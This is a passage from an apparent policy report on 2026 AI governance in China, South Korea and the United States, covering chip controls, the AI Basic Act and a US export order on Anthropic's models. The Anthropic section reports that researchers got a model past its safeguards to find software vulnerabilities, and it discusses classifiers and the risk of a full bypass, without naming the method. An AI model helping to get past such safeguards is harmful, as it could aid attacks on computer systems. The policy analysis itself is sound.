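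Both views fit the evidence if they describe different rules. Regulators are lenient about harm to users and copyright owners, and strict about threats to the party. Industrial growth and political control also conflict less than they did in 2023, because approval has become much faster. The ERNIE Bot delay suggests that regulators would still hold back even a valuable product if companies could not make it politically safe.

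### Rationing Nvidia chips

China's government also restricts purchases of the American chips that the country's AI companies want. It bars state-funded data centres from using foreign chips, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Other companies need approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, for each purchase of Nvidia's H200, the best chip that the US government lets them buy.

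The agency relaxed this policy in July 2026. *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that companies could apply if they explained how many chips they wanted and why, and that the total might be under 200,000. By late August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips on the mainland, a tenth of what their American licences may allow.

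Officials told companies to keep most of the remaining H200s in Hong Kong, which lacks the data-centre capacity to house them. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* calculates that 100,000 H200s would need 125 megawatts of power, while Hong Kong's data centres have a total capacity of about 581 megawatts. Nvidia's stock of about 500,000 chips for Chinese customers would need 625 megawatts.

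China's limited quota for Nvidia H200 imports makes sense as infant-industry protection with an exception for training. *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* (Goel) reports that Chinese companies increasingly use domestic chips to run their models but still rely on Nvidia's to train them. A complete ban on the H200 would therefore put China's AI developers further behind, while unlimited imports would take customers from Huawei. A small quota helps the developers with training and leaves most of the market to Huawei. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) also saw the relaxation as temporary relief for training, with self-sufficiency still the goal.

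This protection makes it harder for Chinese AI developers to get chips. James reports that Huawei can't meet demand for its chips, so some developers have to wait or rent chips abroad. The government accepts this because it expects domestic chips to improve. Nvidia's experience suggests that the policy is working to some extent. Nvidia said in its annual report that exclusion from China had helped competitors build larger groups of customers and software developers, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). The company has an interest in saying so because it wants Washington to let it sell more. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s but was probably "many years behind" in making its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should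 involve humans, Bessent says*.

### Controlling minerals and technology

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and some chipmaking equipment. This gives China a chokepoint of its own. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of these metals.

In October 2025 China announced much broader export controls that resembled American ones. They would have covered some foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. Officials would also have reviewed, case by case, exports for making chips at 14 nanometres or below, or for developing AI with potential military uses. Weeks later China suspended these controls for a year as part of a trade truce, but the April licensing continued. In the same truce, Washington suspended a rule extending its export restrictions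 to companies at least half-owned by firms on its blacklists.

The truce also covered tariffs and farm trade, so it doesn't prove that the threat over rare earths forced Washington to back down. But the United States gave up a new export control at the same time as China did, as the theory of chokepoints would predict. The two governments have since extended the truce to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The October controls should stay suspended until then if both sides keep to it.

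China also tries to stop AI technology and companies from moving abroad. Since 2020 companies have needed a licence to export certain recommendation algorithms, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI-agent company founded in China that had moved to Singapore, complied with rules on technology exports and overseas investment. Such reviews make it harder for founders to escape Chinese and American restrictions by relocating. They may also discourage investors, who often expect to profit by selling a start-up to a larger company. Controls on people are harder to document, but press reports in 2025 said that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States.

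### China's offer to other countries

In July 2025 China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The plan's 13 points cover computing infrastructure, open-source development and shared standards as well as safety. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, signed an agreement on 16 July 2026 to establish the organization in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

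President Xi Jinping presented China's new AI governing body as an answer to the needs of developing countries. He promised them 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is only 1,000 a year for all of them. InfoCom reports that Xi also opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI, an implicit criticism of American chip controls. China makes similar security arguments when it cites cybersecurity as a reason to limit purchases of Nvidia chips.

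China's approach depends on governments, whereas the Brussels effect works through companies. China is inviting governments to join an organisation whose stated aims, such as making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", don't require them to copy Chinese law. Vietnam, a neighbour with a similar political system, adopted a law based on risk categories like the EU's. Cheap models and equipment may give China more influence than its rules do, especially in countries that have trouble getting American chips. Washington's new chip licensing applies to two of the organisation's founding members, Indonesia and Brazil.

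The organisation's relationship with the United Nations is also unclear. China Economic Review describes the organisation as an attempt to shape governance outside the UN system. China's foreign ministry says the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, so the UN doesn't seem to treat the organisation as a rival.

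### The autumn 2026 talks with the United States

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. The first meeting took place in September as part of regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who also handle tariffs, led the meeting.

Later that month Xi made a state visit to Washington. Before meeting him, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). Xi then called publicly for AI to remain under human control.

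China and the United States each published a list of what their leaders had agreed. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes a continuing AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House listed the same two items, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI".

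Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. It doesn't mention military AI. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Trump also told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026).

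| Subject | In writing | Only in American officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | Both governments | They would cover how to test models before release (Bessent) |
| Incident channel | Both governments | It would carry alerts about serious incidents (Bessent) |
| Human control | China only, as something Xi called for | The leaders agreed on it for military decisions (Bessent) |
| Joint guardrails | Neither government | The leaders agreed on some (Trump) |

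Even Bessent's account of the military agreement is unclear. He first said it covered "any military decisions" made with AI, then spoke of "major" military operations. If it covers only major operations, an army could comply by having a person approve an attack while software chose every target. In 2024, President Biden and Xi reached a narrower, more easily defined agreement that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

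The evidence for the incident channel is stronger because both governments have confirmed it. But they haven't said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Companies in both countries would also have to tell their governments about an incident quickly enough for a warning to be useful.

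Since the same officials handle trade and AI, a dispute over one could disrupt the other. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to rented AI chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), but the summit went ahead. The two governments then scheduled another AI dialogue for 27 November, Taiwan's United Daily News reported.

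## South Korea's single law for promoting and regulating AI

South Korea put its AI rules and subsidies in one law, the AI Basic Act, while China's government spreads them across many documents. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT carries out most of it, so it both hands out support and enforces companies' duties. In the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English list of the Act's articles (2026), 17 articles deal with developing AI technology and industry, and only six place duties on companies.

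### Why one law does both

Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, traces the law's combination of promotion and regulation to a political bargain. The ministry mainly wanted a legal basis for supporting AI, but it needed the votes of progressive lawmakers, who were close to civil-society groups that wanted strict rules like the EU's. In 2023, the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting the principle "allow first, regulate later" from an earlier bill, which lapsed the next year. In December 2024, parliament passed a new version without the principle.

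Park also thinks the ministry chose a law covering every industry because this expanded its own authority. Park knows the process well but isn't neutral, having advised the ministry not to copy the EU and later joined the presidential AI council, which wants the law amended.

### Support for industry

The law requires the ministry to run a central platform where companies can find training data, usually for free. National and local governments can designate AI clusters, build sites for testing products and help companies set up data centres. Small firms get priority in all AI support. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) objects to this priority because large firms do most of the investing and exporting. It also reports that the government planned to spend 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) on AI in 2026, three times as much as the year before.

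Parliament later added more support. Since July 2026, public bodies have had to consider AI products first when they buy. Officials aren't liable for losses from those products unless they acted intentionally or with gross negligence, according to Asia Business Daily.

Data centres needed a separate law because power shortages and complicated permits were holding back investment. Parliament passed it in May 2026, and it takes effect in February 2027, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. Among other concessions, developers will be able to get permits through a single office, and smaller data centres outside the Seoul region won't need an assessment of their effect on the power grid (Asia Business Daily, *Government to Prepare Subordinate Statutes for AI Data Center Special Act*).

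### The duties and the fines

| Who has the duty | When it applies | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of high-impact AI | The system could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in one of ten areas, such as healthcare, hiring or lending | Plan for risks, explain results, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records |
| Providers of generative AI | They offer it as a product or service | Tell users in advance and label the output |
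| Developers of very large models | Training took at least 10²⁶ calculations, the technology is state of the art, and the effects could be broad and serious | Identify and reduce risks, monitor accidents and report to the ministry |
| Foreign companies with no office in South Korea | They had 1 trillion won ($662 million) in total revenue, 10 billion won ($6.6 million) in AI revenue or a million daily Korean users, or the ministry has fined them before | Appoint a local representative |

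Companies must label realistic fake images, video and audio in a way that people can see or hear. For other AI output that users download or share, companies may put a hidden label in the file, but they must also add at least one notice that people can see or hear. These rules apply to companies that provide AI tools, not the people who use them. Park points out that this leaves out the individuals who make most deepfakes.

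The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is a less serious threat than the ministry's power to suspend a service. A company can be fined for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a representative or disobeying an order from the ministry. Officials say they will first order a company to comply and fine it only if it ignores the order, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. For a foreign company that only just reaches the threshold for AI revenue, the maximum fine is 0.3% of that revenue, compared with up to 3% of all sales under the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

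The ministry won't investigate or fine companies for at least the first year, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human-rights violations, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The ministry may extend this grace period, depending on international standards and market conditions.

### Whom the duties reach

In January 2026 the ministry said that no domestic service yet counted as high-impact and that no model anywhere met the criteria for very large models. The second claim is debatable. Park cites Epoch AI's estimate that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train, five times the threshold for training compute. The ministry must either doubt such estimates or think that Grok 4 doesn't meet the other two criteria.

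No Korean model had reached the threshold when Park wrote. According to *Could you be fined for AI content?* (Cho, 2026), officials expect only a handful of companies, such as Google and OpenAI, to have to appoint a representative. So two of the four sets of duties may for now apply only to foreign companies.

The requirement that foreign AI companies appoint a local representative probably isn't meant to keep out American competitors, although it looks protectionist, because it costs a company like Google very little. Korean companies already have a local address where regulators can reach them, and the duties for very large models would also apply to Korean developers whose models met the criteria. South Korea does have unusually strong domestic platforms to protect. Naver had 63% of the search market in 2025, compared with Google's 30%.

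### Complaints that the law protects the wrong people

When a company buys hiring software and uses it to screen a job applicant, the EU's AI Act gives both the developer and the employer duties meant to protect the applicant. The Korean law mostly protects "users", and the ministry's guidelines treat the employer as the user. The developer must therefore protect the employer, which has no duties under the law. The law likewise protects a hospital that buys diagnostic software more clearly than it protects the patients.

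Park explains that the ministry adopted this interpretation to spare ordinary businesses that use AI. Under the law, providers should assess how high-impact AI affects people's basic rights, but they face no penalty if they don't.

Four civil-society groups, including the lawyers' association Minbyun, said in January that the law ignored citizens' safety and human rights. They had also wanted it to ban some uses of AI, as the EU does. The National Human Rights Commission asked for stronger protection in the detailed rules and opposed postponing the duties.

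The government has partly accepted the criticism. The ministry's guidelines recommend that developers consider people who are affected by AI without using it, although the law doesn't clearly require this. The presidential council went further and told the ministry to amend the law so that it protects "affected persons". The ministry has set up a task force, but Park is unsure how much of the council's request it will adopt.

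### Complaints from start-ups

Before the law took effect, the Startup Alliance surveyed 101 Korean AI start-ups and found that 98% had no system for complying with it and nearly half weren't familiar with its details (Mok, 2026, *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*). The figures don't measure how much compliance would cost, and many of the start-ups may only have to label their output.

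The complaint that the law is vague is more convincing. A company has to decide for itself whether its product is high-impact. It can ask the ministry, but the answer may take up to 60 days, which is a long time for a start-up waiting to launch. In July 2026, six months after the law took effect, companies were still unsure about the criteria, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).

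*South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry refused to suspend the duties but promised to enforce them flexibly. The ministry also opened a help desk and published guidelines. But by exempting businesses that use AI, the guidelines left more of the duties with companies that resell it, and Park notes that many of these are start-ups. A start-up that resells hiring software could have to protect a customer much larger than itself. The same law gives small firms priority for support, but some of that support may only offset costs the law imposes.

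Japan avoided most of these disputes with its AI Promotion Act of 2025, which has no penalties. Park describes it as a "soft law" approach that relies on government guidance, cooperation and international norms. Japanese start-ups have less to worry about, but people harmed by AI have to rely on other laws. While South Korea isn't collecting fines, the two laws differ less in practice than in their wording. But the Korean ministry can start enforcing the Korean law's duties when the grace period ends, whereas Japan would first have to pass a law creating such duties.

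### Choosing national AI models

The ministry also runs a competition to develop Korean foundation models, general-purpose models that other companies can build on. It justifies the competition with the independence argument. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that such models had become more urgent for national security and economic sovereignty as countries began to restrict exports, according to 오마이뉴스's *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*.

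Five teams competed in the first round. They could use open-source designs but had to train their own parameters from scratch. Teams also had to be able to develop and control their models themselves, according to ZDNet Korea's *K-AI 국가대표 대결 '3파전'으로…패자부활전 변수*. In January 2026 LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage passed. The ministry had planned to drop one team but dropped two, Naver Cloud and NC AI, after considering its policy criteria as well as scores. NC AI had reportedly received its chips about a month late from Naver Cloud, a rival team.

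The ministry then opened an extra place, which went to Motif Technologies. In August the four teams competed again for a total of 100 points:

| Part of the evaluation | Maximum points | Average score | Gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Ten experts | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| Users, including 185 members of the public | 25 | 17.6 | 5.0 |

Motif came last overall, even though its model had the highest score of the four on Artificial Analysis' index. Ryu said Motif had done worse than the others on usability, according to 정 (2026), in *[뉴스줌인] 독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락…'사용성'이 승부 갈랐다*. 경향신문's *독파모, LG·SK·업스테이지 ‘3파전’* reports that the ministry also said no single part of the evaluation was decisive and the teams were close.

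Whether this was a good decision depends on the programme's aim. If it is to get Korean offices and factories to use Korean AI, usability deserves a lot of weight. If it is to have a powerful model in case foreign ones become unavailable, dropping the team with the best benchmark result is harder to defend.

The best Korean model trailed the world's best by 19 points on the index in January (32 against 51) and by 16 in August (47 against 63), according to 이 in *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*. That put South Korea third, behind the United States and China. But the programme's best evidence of progress, the score of 47, came from Motif, the team it has just dropped. The other three teams all scored at least 31.

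Each remaining team will get about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, up from 768 in the first half of the year. This support is worth 120 billion won (about $80 million) in total, or just over 1% of the government's planned AI budget for 2026. It leaves the teams dependent on American chips, although Upstage has worked with the Korean chip designer FuriosaAI. The ministry plans to choose two final teams in early 2027. But Ryu said there was broad agreement on redesigning the programme, because picking a few winners may not be enough to compete with the leading foreign developers.

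### Can one ministry do both jobs?

The ministry gives chips to LG, SK Telecom and Upstage, and would also have to investigate them if their products broke the law. This gives it a reason to be lenient, since punishing a national champion would make its own programme look bad.

The ministry describes the law as mainly a way to develop the industry, and has so far interpreted "high-impact" so narrowly that no domestic service qualifies. The grace period should have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium", according to ministry documents quoted in IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*.

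But combining promotion and regulation in one law may not be the cause. The EU also delayed its high-risk rules, though its law didn't combine them with industrial support. China's internet regulator softened its draft rules after economic ministries became involved. Governments that want a stronger AI industry seem to relax their rules however they divide the work of promoting and regulating AI.

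ITIF sees the opposite danger, that badly designed duties will undermine the law's support for industry. It recommends leaving regulation to the ministries that know each sector, such as health or transport. The evidence for this danger is weaker, because the government has delayed fines and few companies have heavy duties. The main harm so far is probably uncertainty.

Combining promotion and regulation in one law could have helped both aims. Public bodies must give priority to high-impact products whose providers have assessed the effects on people's rights. The developer of a hospital AI system, for example, could have a commercial reason to do the assessment if it helped win government contracts. But the rule can't help Korean developers as long as the ministry says that no domestic service is high-impact.

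The political bargain behind the AI Basic Act may also be weakening. Supporters of industry once needed to include the act's duties to get their bill through parliament. In 2026 they passed the data-centre law separately, with support from both main parties, so they may have less reason to accept stronger protections when parliament amends the act.

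## The 2026 US order restricting foreign access to Anthropic's models

South Korea's science ministry says the country needs its own AI models because other states have begun to restrict exports. The United States imposed such a restriction in June 2026, when it required a licence for any foreigner to use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, the newest models from the American company Anthropic. American officials had previously applied the denial argument mostly to chips and chipmaking tools, but this time they applied it to a product that people use over the internet.

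### The voluntary review of 2 June

In May Trump was about to sign an executive order on reviewing powerful AI models before release. According to Lawfare, the White House cancelled the signing hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders had called to object. Critics said the draft would slow American developers in the race with China, and some feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement.

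Trump signed a revised version on 2 June, which cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30. If America leads China by seven months, 90 days is more than two-fifths of the lead and 30 days is about a seventh, so the critics won a real concession. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as the order is called, the review has three steps:

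1. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models".
2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else outside the company.
3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

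Developers can decline to take part. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

### The shutdown and its end

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and blocked requests that could help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

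Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company needed a licence to transfer either model to any other country or to any "foreign person" (quoted in News Times, 2026). That term covers everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the restriction also applied inside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

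Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality and reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for all customers, including Americans. Its older models stayed online, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued that evening.

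| Date | Event | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Lutnick requires a licence and Anthropic shuts down both models | No customers |
| 26 June | Lutnick exempts a list of organisations | Mythos 5: listed US organisations. Fable 5: still no customers |
| 26 June | OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 as a limited preview | A small group of partners known to the government |
| 30 June | Lutnick lifts the controls | Fable 5: everyone, from 1 July. Mythos 5: approved US organisations |
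| 8 July | The administration lets OpenAI go ahead with a broad launch | GPT-5.6: the general public, once OpenAI releases it |

The 26 June exemption also let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Before Lutnick lifted the controls, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier blocks the technique that had worried officials in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, prompt warnings about weaknesses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick said publicly that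 the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Another developer would learn little from this about how to avoid a similar order.

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone at once. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, instead announced a limited preview, which he called "bad news", and said the company was acting at the government's request. OpenAI said this was the best way to reach a wider release, but it didn't want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE (2026).

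### How a letter became an export control

BIS, the Commerce Department's export agency, usually controls a technology by publishing a rule. It can act faster by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export and takes effect without public comment. BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

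One of the two legal grounds Lutnick gave was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert quoted in Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* said the department had never used this power before.

The other ground was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick used this rule about particular countries to restrict people from every country, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, so the licence requirement covered a hospital in Sydney as well as Chinese spy agencies.

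Both grounds require an export. Export law covers some transfers that never cross a border. If a company in California gives controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in the next room, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to China. But someone who uses Fable 5 online receives only answers to their questions, while the model itself stays on a server.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that the government might want to control:

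| What counts as the export | Who would lose access | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's trained parameters | Foreign employees who handle them | Customers never receive them, so the control wouldn't affect customers |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who ask for them | Officials would have to show that the company's filters don't stop such answers |
| Any use of the model | All foreign users | Export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of software |

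Lutnick chose the broadest control, which is also the hardest to defend legally. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The law firm Mayer Brown notes on Mondaq that these opinions were still on the agency's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests members thought BIS lacked this power.

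The government could answer that access to a model sometimes amounts to a transfer, because it makes distillation possible. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of distilling its models. Harvard Law Review finds the argument weak, because giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that a computer runs isn't a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

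Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Since Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, the court may never decide the question. BIS has continued to regulate remote access, however, and in November it restricted the rental of advanced chips to Chinese companies.

### Why did the government act?

The best-documented reason for the order is a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic confirms that Amazon researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and that the government acted after learning of their report. Sacks gave a similar account without naming Amazon.

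The two sides disagree about how serious the weakness was. Sacks said it could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the administration turned to export controls only after hours of pleading with Anthropic had failed. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that less capable models could find them too. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release. All of these people had an interest in how the public saw the dispute. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's own testers later agreed that the safeguards were very strong.

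There is much less evidence for a second explanation, that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that it comes from a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised it. In his letter, Lutnick mentioned a risk that military intelligence services in China or Russia might use the models, but this concern about future use doesn't show that anyone had already gained access.

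Some critics suspect the order was revenge. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June letter as proof that he had been right to drop Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. But two weeks later it asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, takes this as a sign that Anthropic wasn't a special case.

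Rivalry inside the administration may also have contributed to the letter. Officials and their outside advisers had fought over the executive order, which gave the lead to intelligence and cybersecurity agencies rather than the civilian office that had been testing frontier models. The Commerce Department had a testing agreement with Anthropic while the Pentagon was blacklisting it. These facts show that the administration was divided, but not that the division caused the letter.

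No single motive explains the government's actions well. Protecting American industry is a poor explanation, because the letter cost an American company sales. Safety alone doesn't explain why officials treated models with the same abilities differently. Officials trying to weaken China could have exempted allies first, but the first exemptions went to American organisations. British users lost Fable 5 along with everyone else, even though the UK AI Security Institute had helped test its safeguards. Officials acting in a hurry, with a tool made for other purposes, could have produced this result without any larger plan.

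### Did the order make the United States safer?

Hoefer describes two ways to decide whether a model needs controls. Officials can ask whether it lets an adversary do something new, or they can restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too.

The order looks weak by the first standard. In Anthropic's tests, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, so China already had a substitute for that task. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

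The second standard gives the government a better case. The Amazon report concerned one technique, but Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so anyone who got past all of Fable's safeguards might have gained access to hacking abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release to the public. Nobody had found a way to bypass all the safeguards, but Anthropic expected that someone eventually would. Officials can't take back what an attacker has learned, so waiting for proof could mean acting too late.

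This is a reasonable argument for acting quickly, but not for restricting access by nationality. An American criminal could misuse Fable 5 as easily as a foreign one, and most foreign users were harmless. Anthropic also needed its foreign researchers to help fix the problem. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, the letter would have barred its own foreign staff from the model while still allowing dangerous Americans to use it.

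The shutdown also hurt people who use AI to defend computer systems. CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic relations, argues that the shutdown angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. An outage of less than three weeks may not drive many customers away, but businesses could reasonably worry about building a product on a model that Washington might switch off again.

The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing findings with government testers if those findings can lead to enforcement. In this case, another company's research helped trigger the shutdown, and a developer might now hesitate to tell officials about a weakness in its own model.

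### Is this a licence in practice?

Conner (2026) calls the outcome a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare in October. Conner had argued this at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. On this view, Lutnick's treatment of Anthropic showed other developers what could happen if they refused a request, so OpenAI's consent was voluntary in name only. Critics on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats both cases as confirmation that the executive order had really set up involuntary licensing.

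The export controls may not legally contradict the order's disclaimer, though Conner sees a stark contradiction between them. The disclaimer says only that one section of the order doesn't authorise a licence, and Lutnick relied on export law instead. For Anthropic, the 12 June requirement was a licence in the ordinary sense, since ignoring it could bring criminal and civil penalties. But it covered only foreign users of two models.

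The GPT-5.6 launch is the better test of the claim because OpenAI faced a request rather than a legal order. The company changed its launch, gave the government its partners' names and waited about two weeks for approval, which is close to how a licence works. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit that had no basis in law. But they can do so only if someone sues, and a company that expects approval within weeks has little reason to fight the government for months.

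The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump that supports the order, says it standardises what companies were already doing. OpenAI, for example, already had a programme that gave trusted defenders early access to its models. The institute's description fits the order's text, but it explains less well why OpenAI delayed a planned public launch.

Officials finished the detailed framework around the end of July but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the 30-day review, the developer would have to limit its employees' access to the model. That could slow research as well as sales, since developers use their best models to build the next ones.

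The framework excludes open-weight models, including many of China's best. This makes some sense, since the government can't recall downloaded copies. But it also means a closed American model may be delayed a month while a Chinese competitor is available immediately, as supporters of the speed argument had feared.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the framework and related documents. In October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). Officials have good reason to keep their hacking tests secret, but less reason to hide the procedure. Companies need to know the procedure to plan a launch, and outsiders need it to check that officials treat competitors equally.

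The phrase "licensing in practice" describes June and early July well. Whether it still fits depends on what would happen to a company that refused a review, which the public can't know because the framework is unpublished. A formal licensing law might protect companies more than the current arrangement does, because it could set published criteria and a right of appeal. Anthropic objected to the June letter but says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set by law.

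The Atlantic Council proposes requiring officials to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending a widely used model, and to send it to Congress within 48 hours. Emergency orders would expire after 30 days unless officials had new evidence. The time limit wouldn't have shortened the Anthropic case, which ended after 18 days, but requiring a written finding might have prevented it.

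Researchers at RUSI, a British defence think tank, see the episode as part of the securitisation of frontier AI. The term fits this order better than it fits most AI policy, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited national security to take a product away overnight. But he used existing law and wrote in private, without first persuading any audience that the threat justified emergency measures.

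### The lesson Australia's scientists drew

The order gave people outside the United States new evidence for the independence argument. In its *Submission* to a parliamentary committee, the Australian Academy of Science noted that Australian researchers and companies had lost access to the world's most advanced models in June. It said the interruption had been short but warned that nobody could predict how long the next one would last.

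The academy wants Australia to spend A$200 million a year for ten years on high-performance computing. It also wants the country to build specialised models for problems such as bushfires and damage to the Great Barrier Reef, and to partner with several countries to secure access to frontier models. Its members would benefit from much of this spending, but that doesn't make the risk less real.

The June episode supports the academy's worry more strongly than it supports some parts of its plan. A company that uses Fable 5 to write software couldn't replace it with a bushfire model, and Australian data centres would still need imported chips. The academy overstates the loss when it says the controls left Australia without frontier AI. Anthropic's older models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available, and Anthropic found that both could do the task that had alarmed the US government.

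Keeping accounts with several developers would therefore have protected most Australian users in June, at little cost. It would help less if the United States restricted all its leading developers at once. Australia could prepare for that by running an open-weight model on its own computers, where American officials could not switch it off, though the model would probably be less capable than Fable 5.

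## How the US AI Safety Institute became a centre for standards and competition

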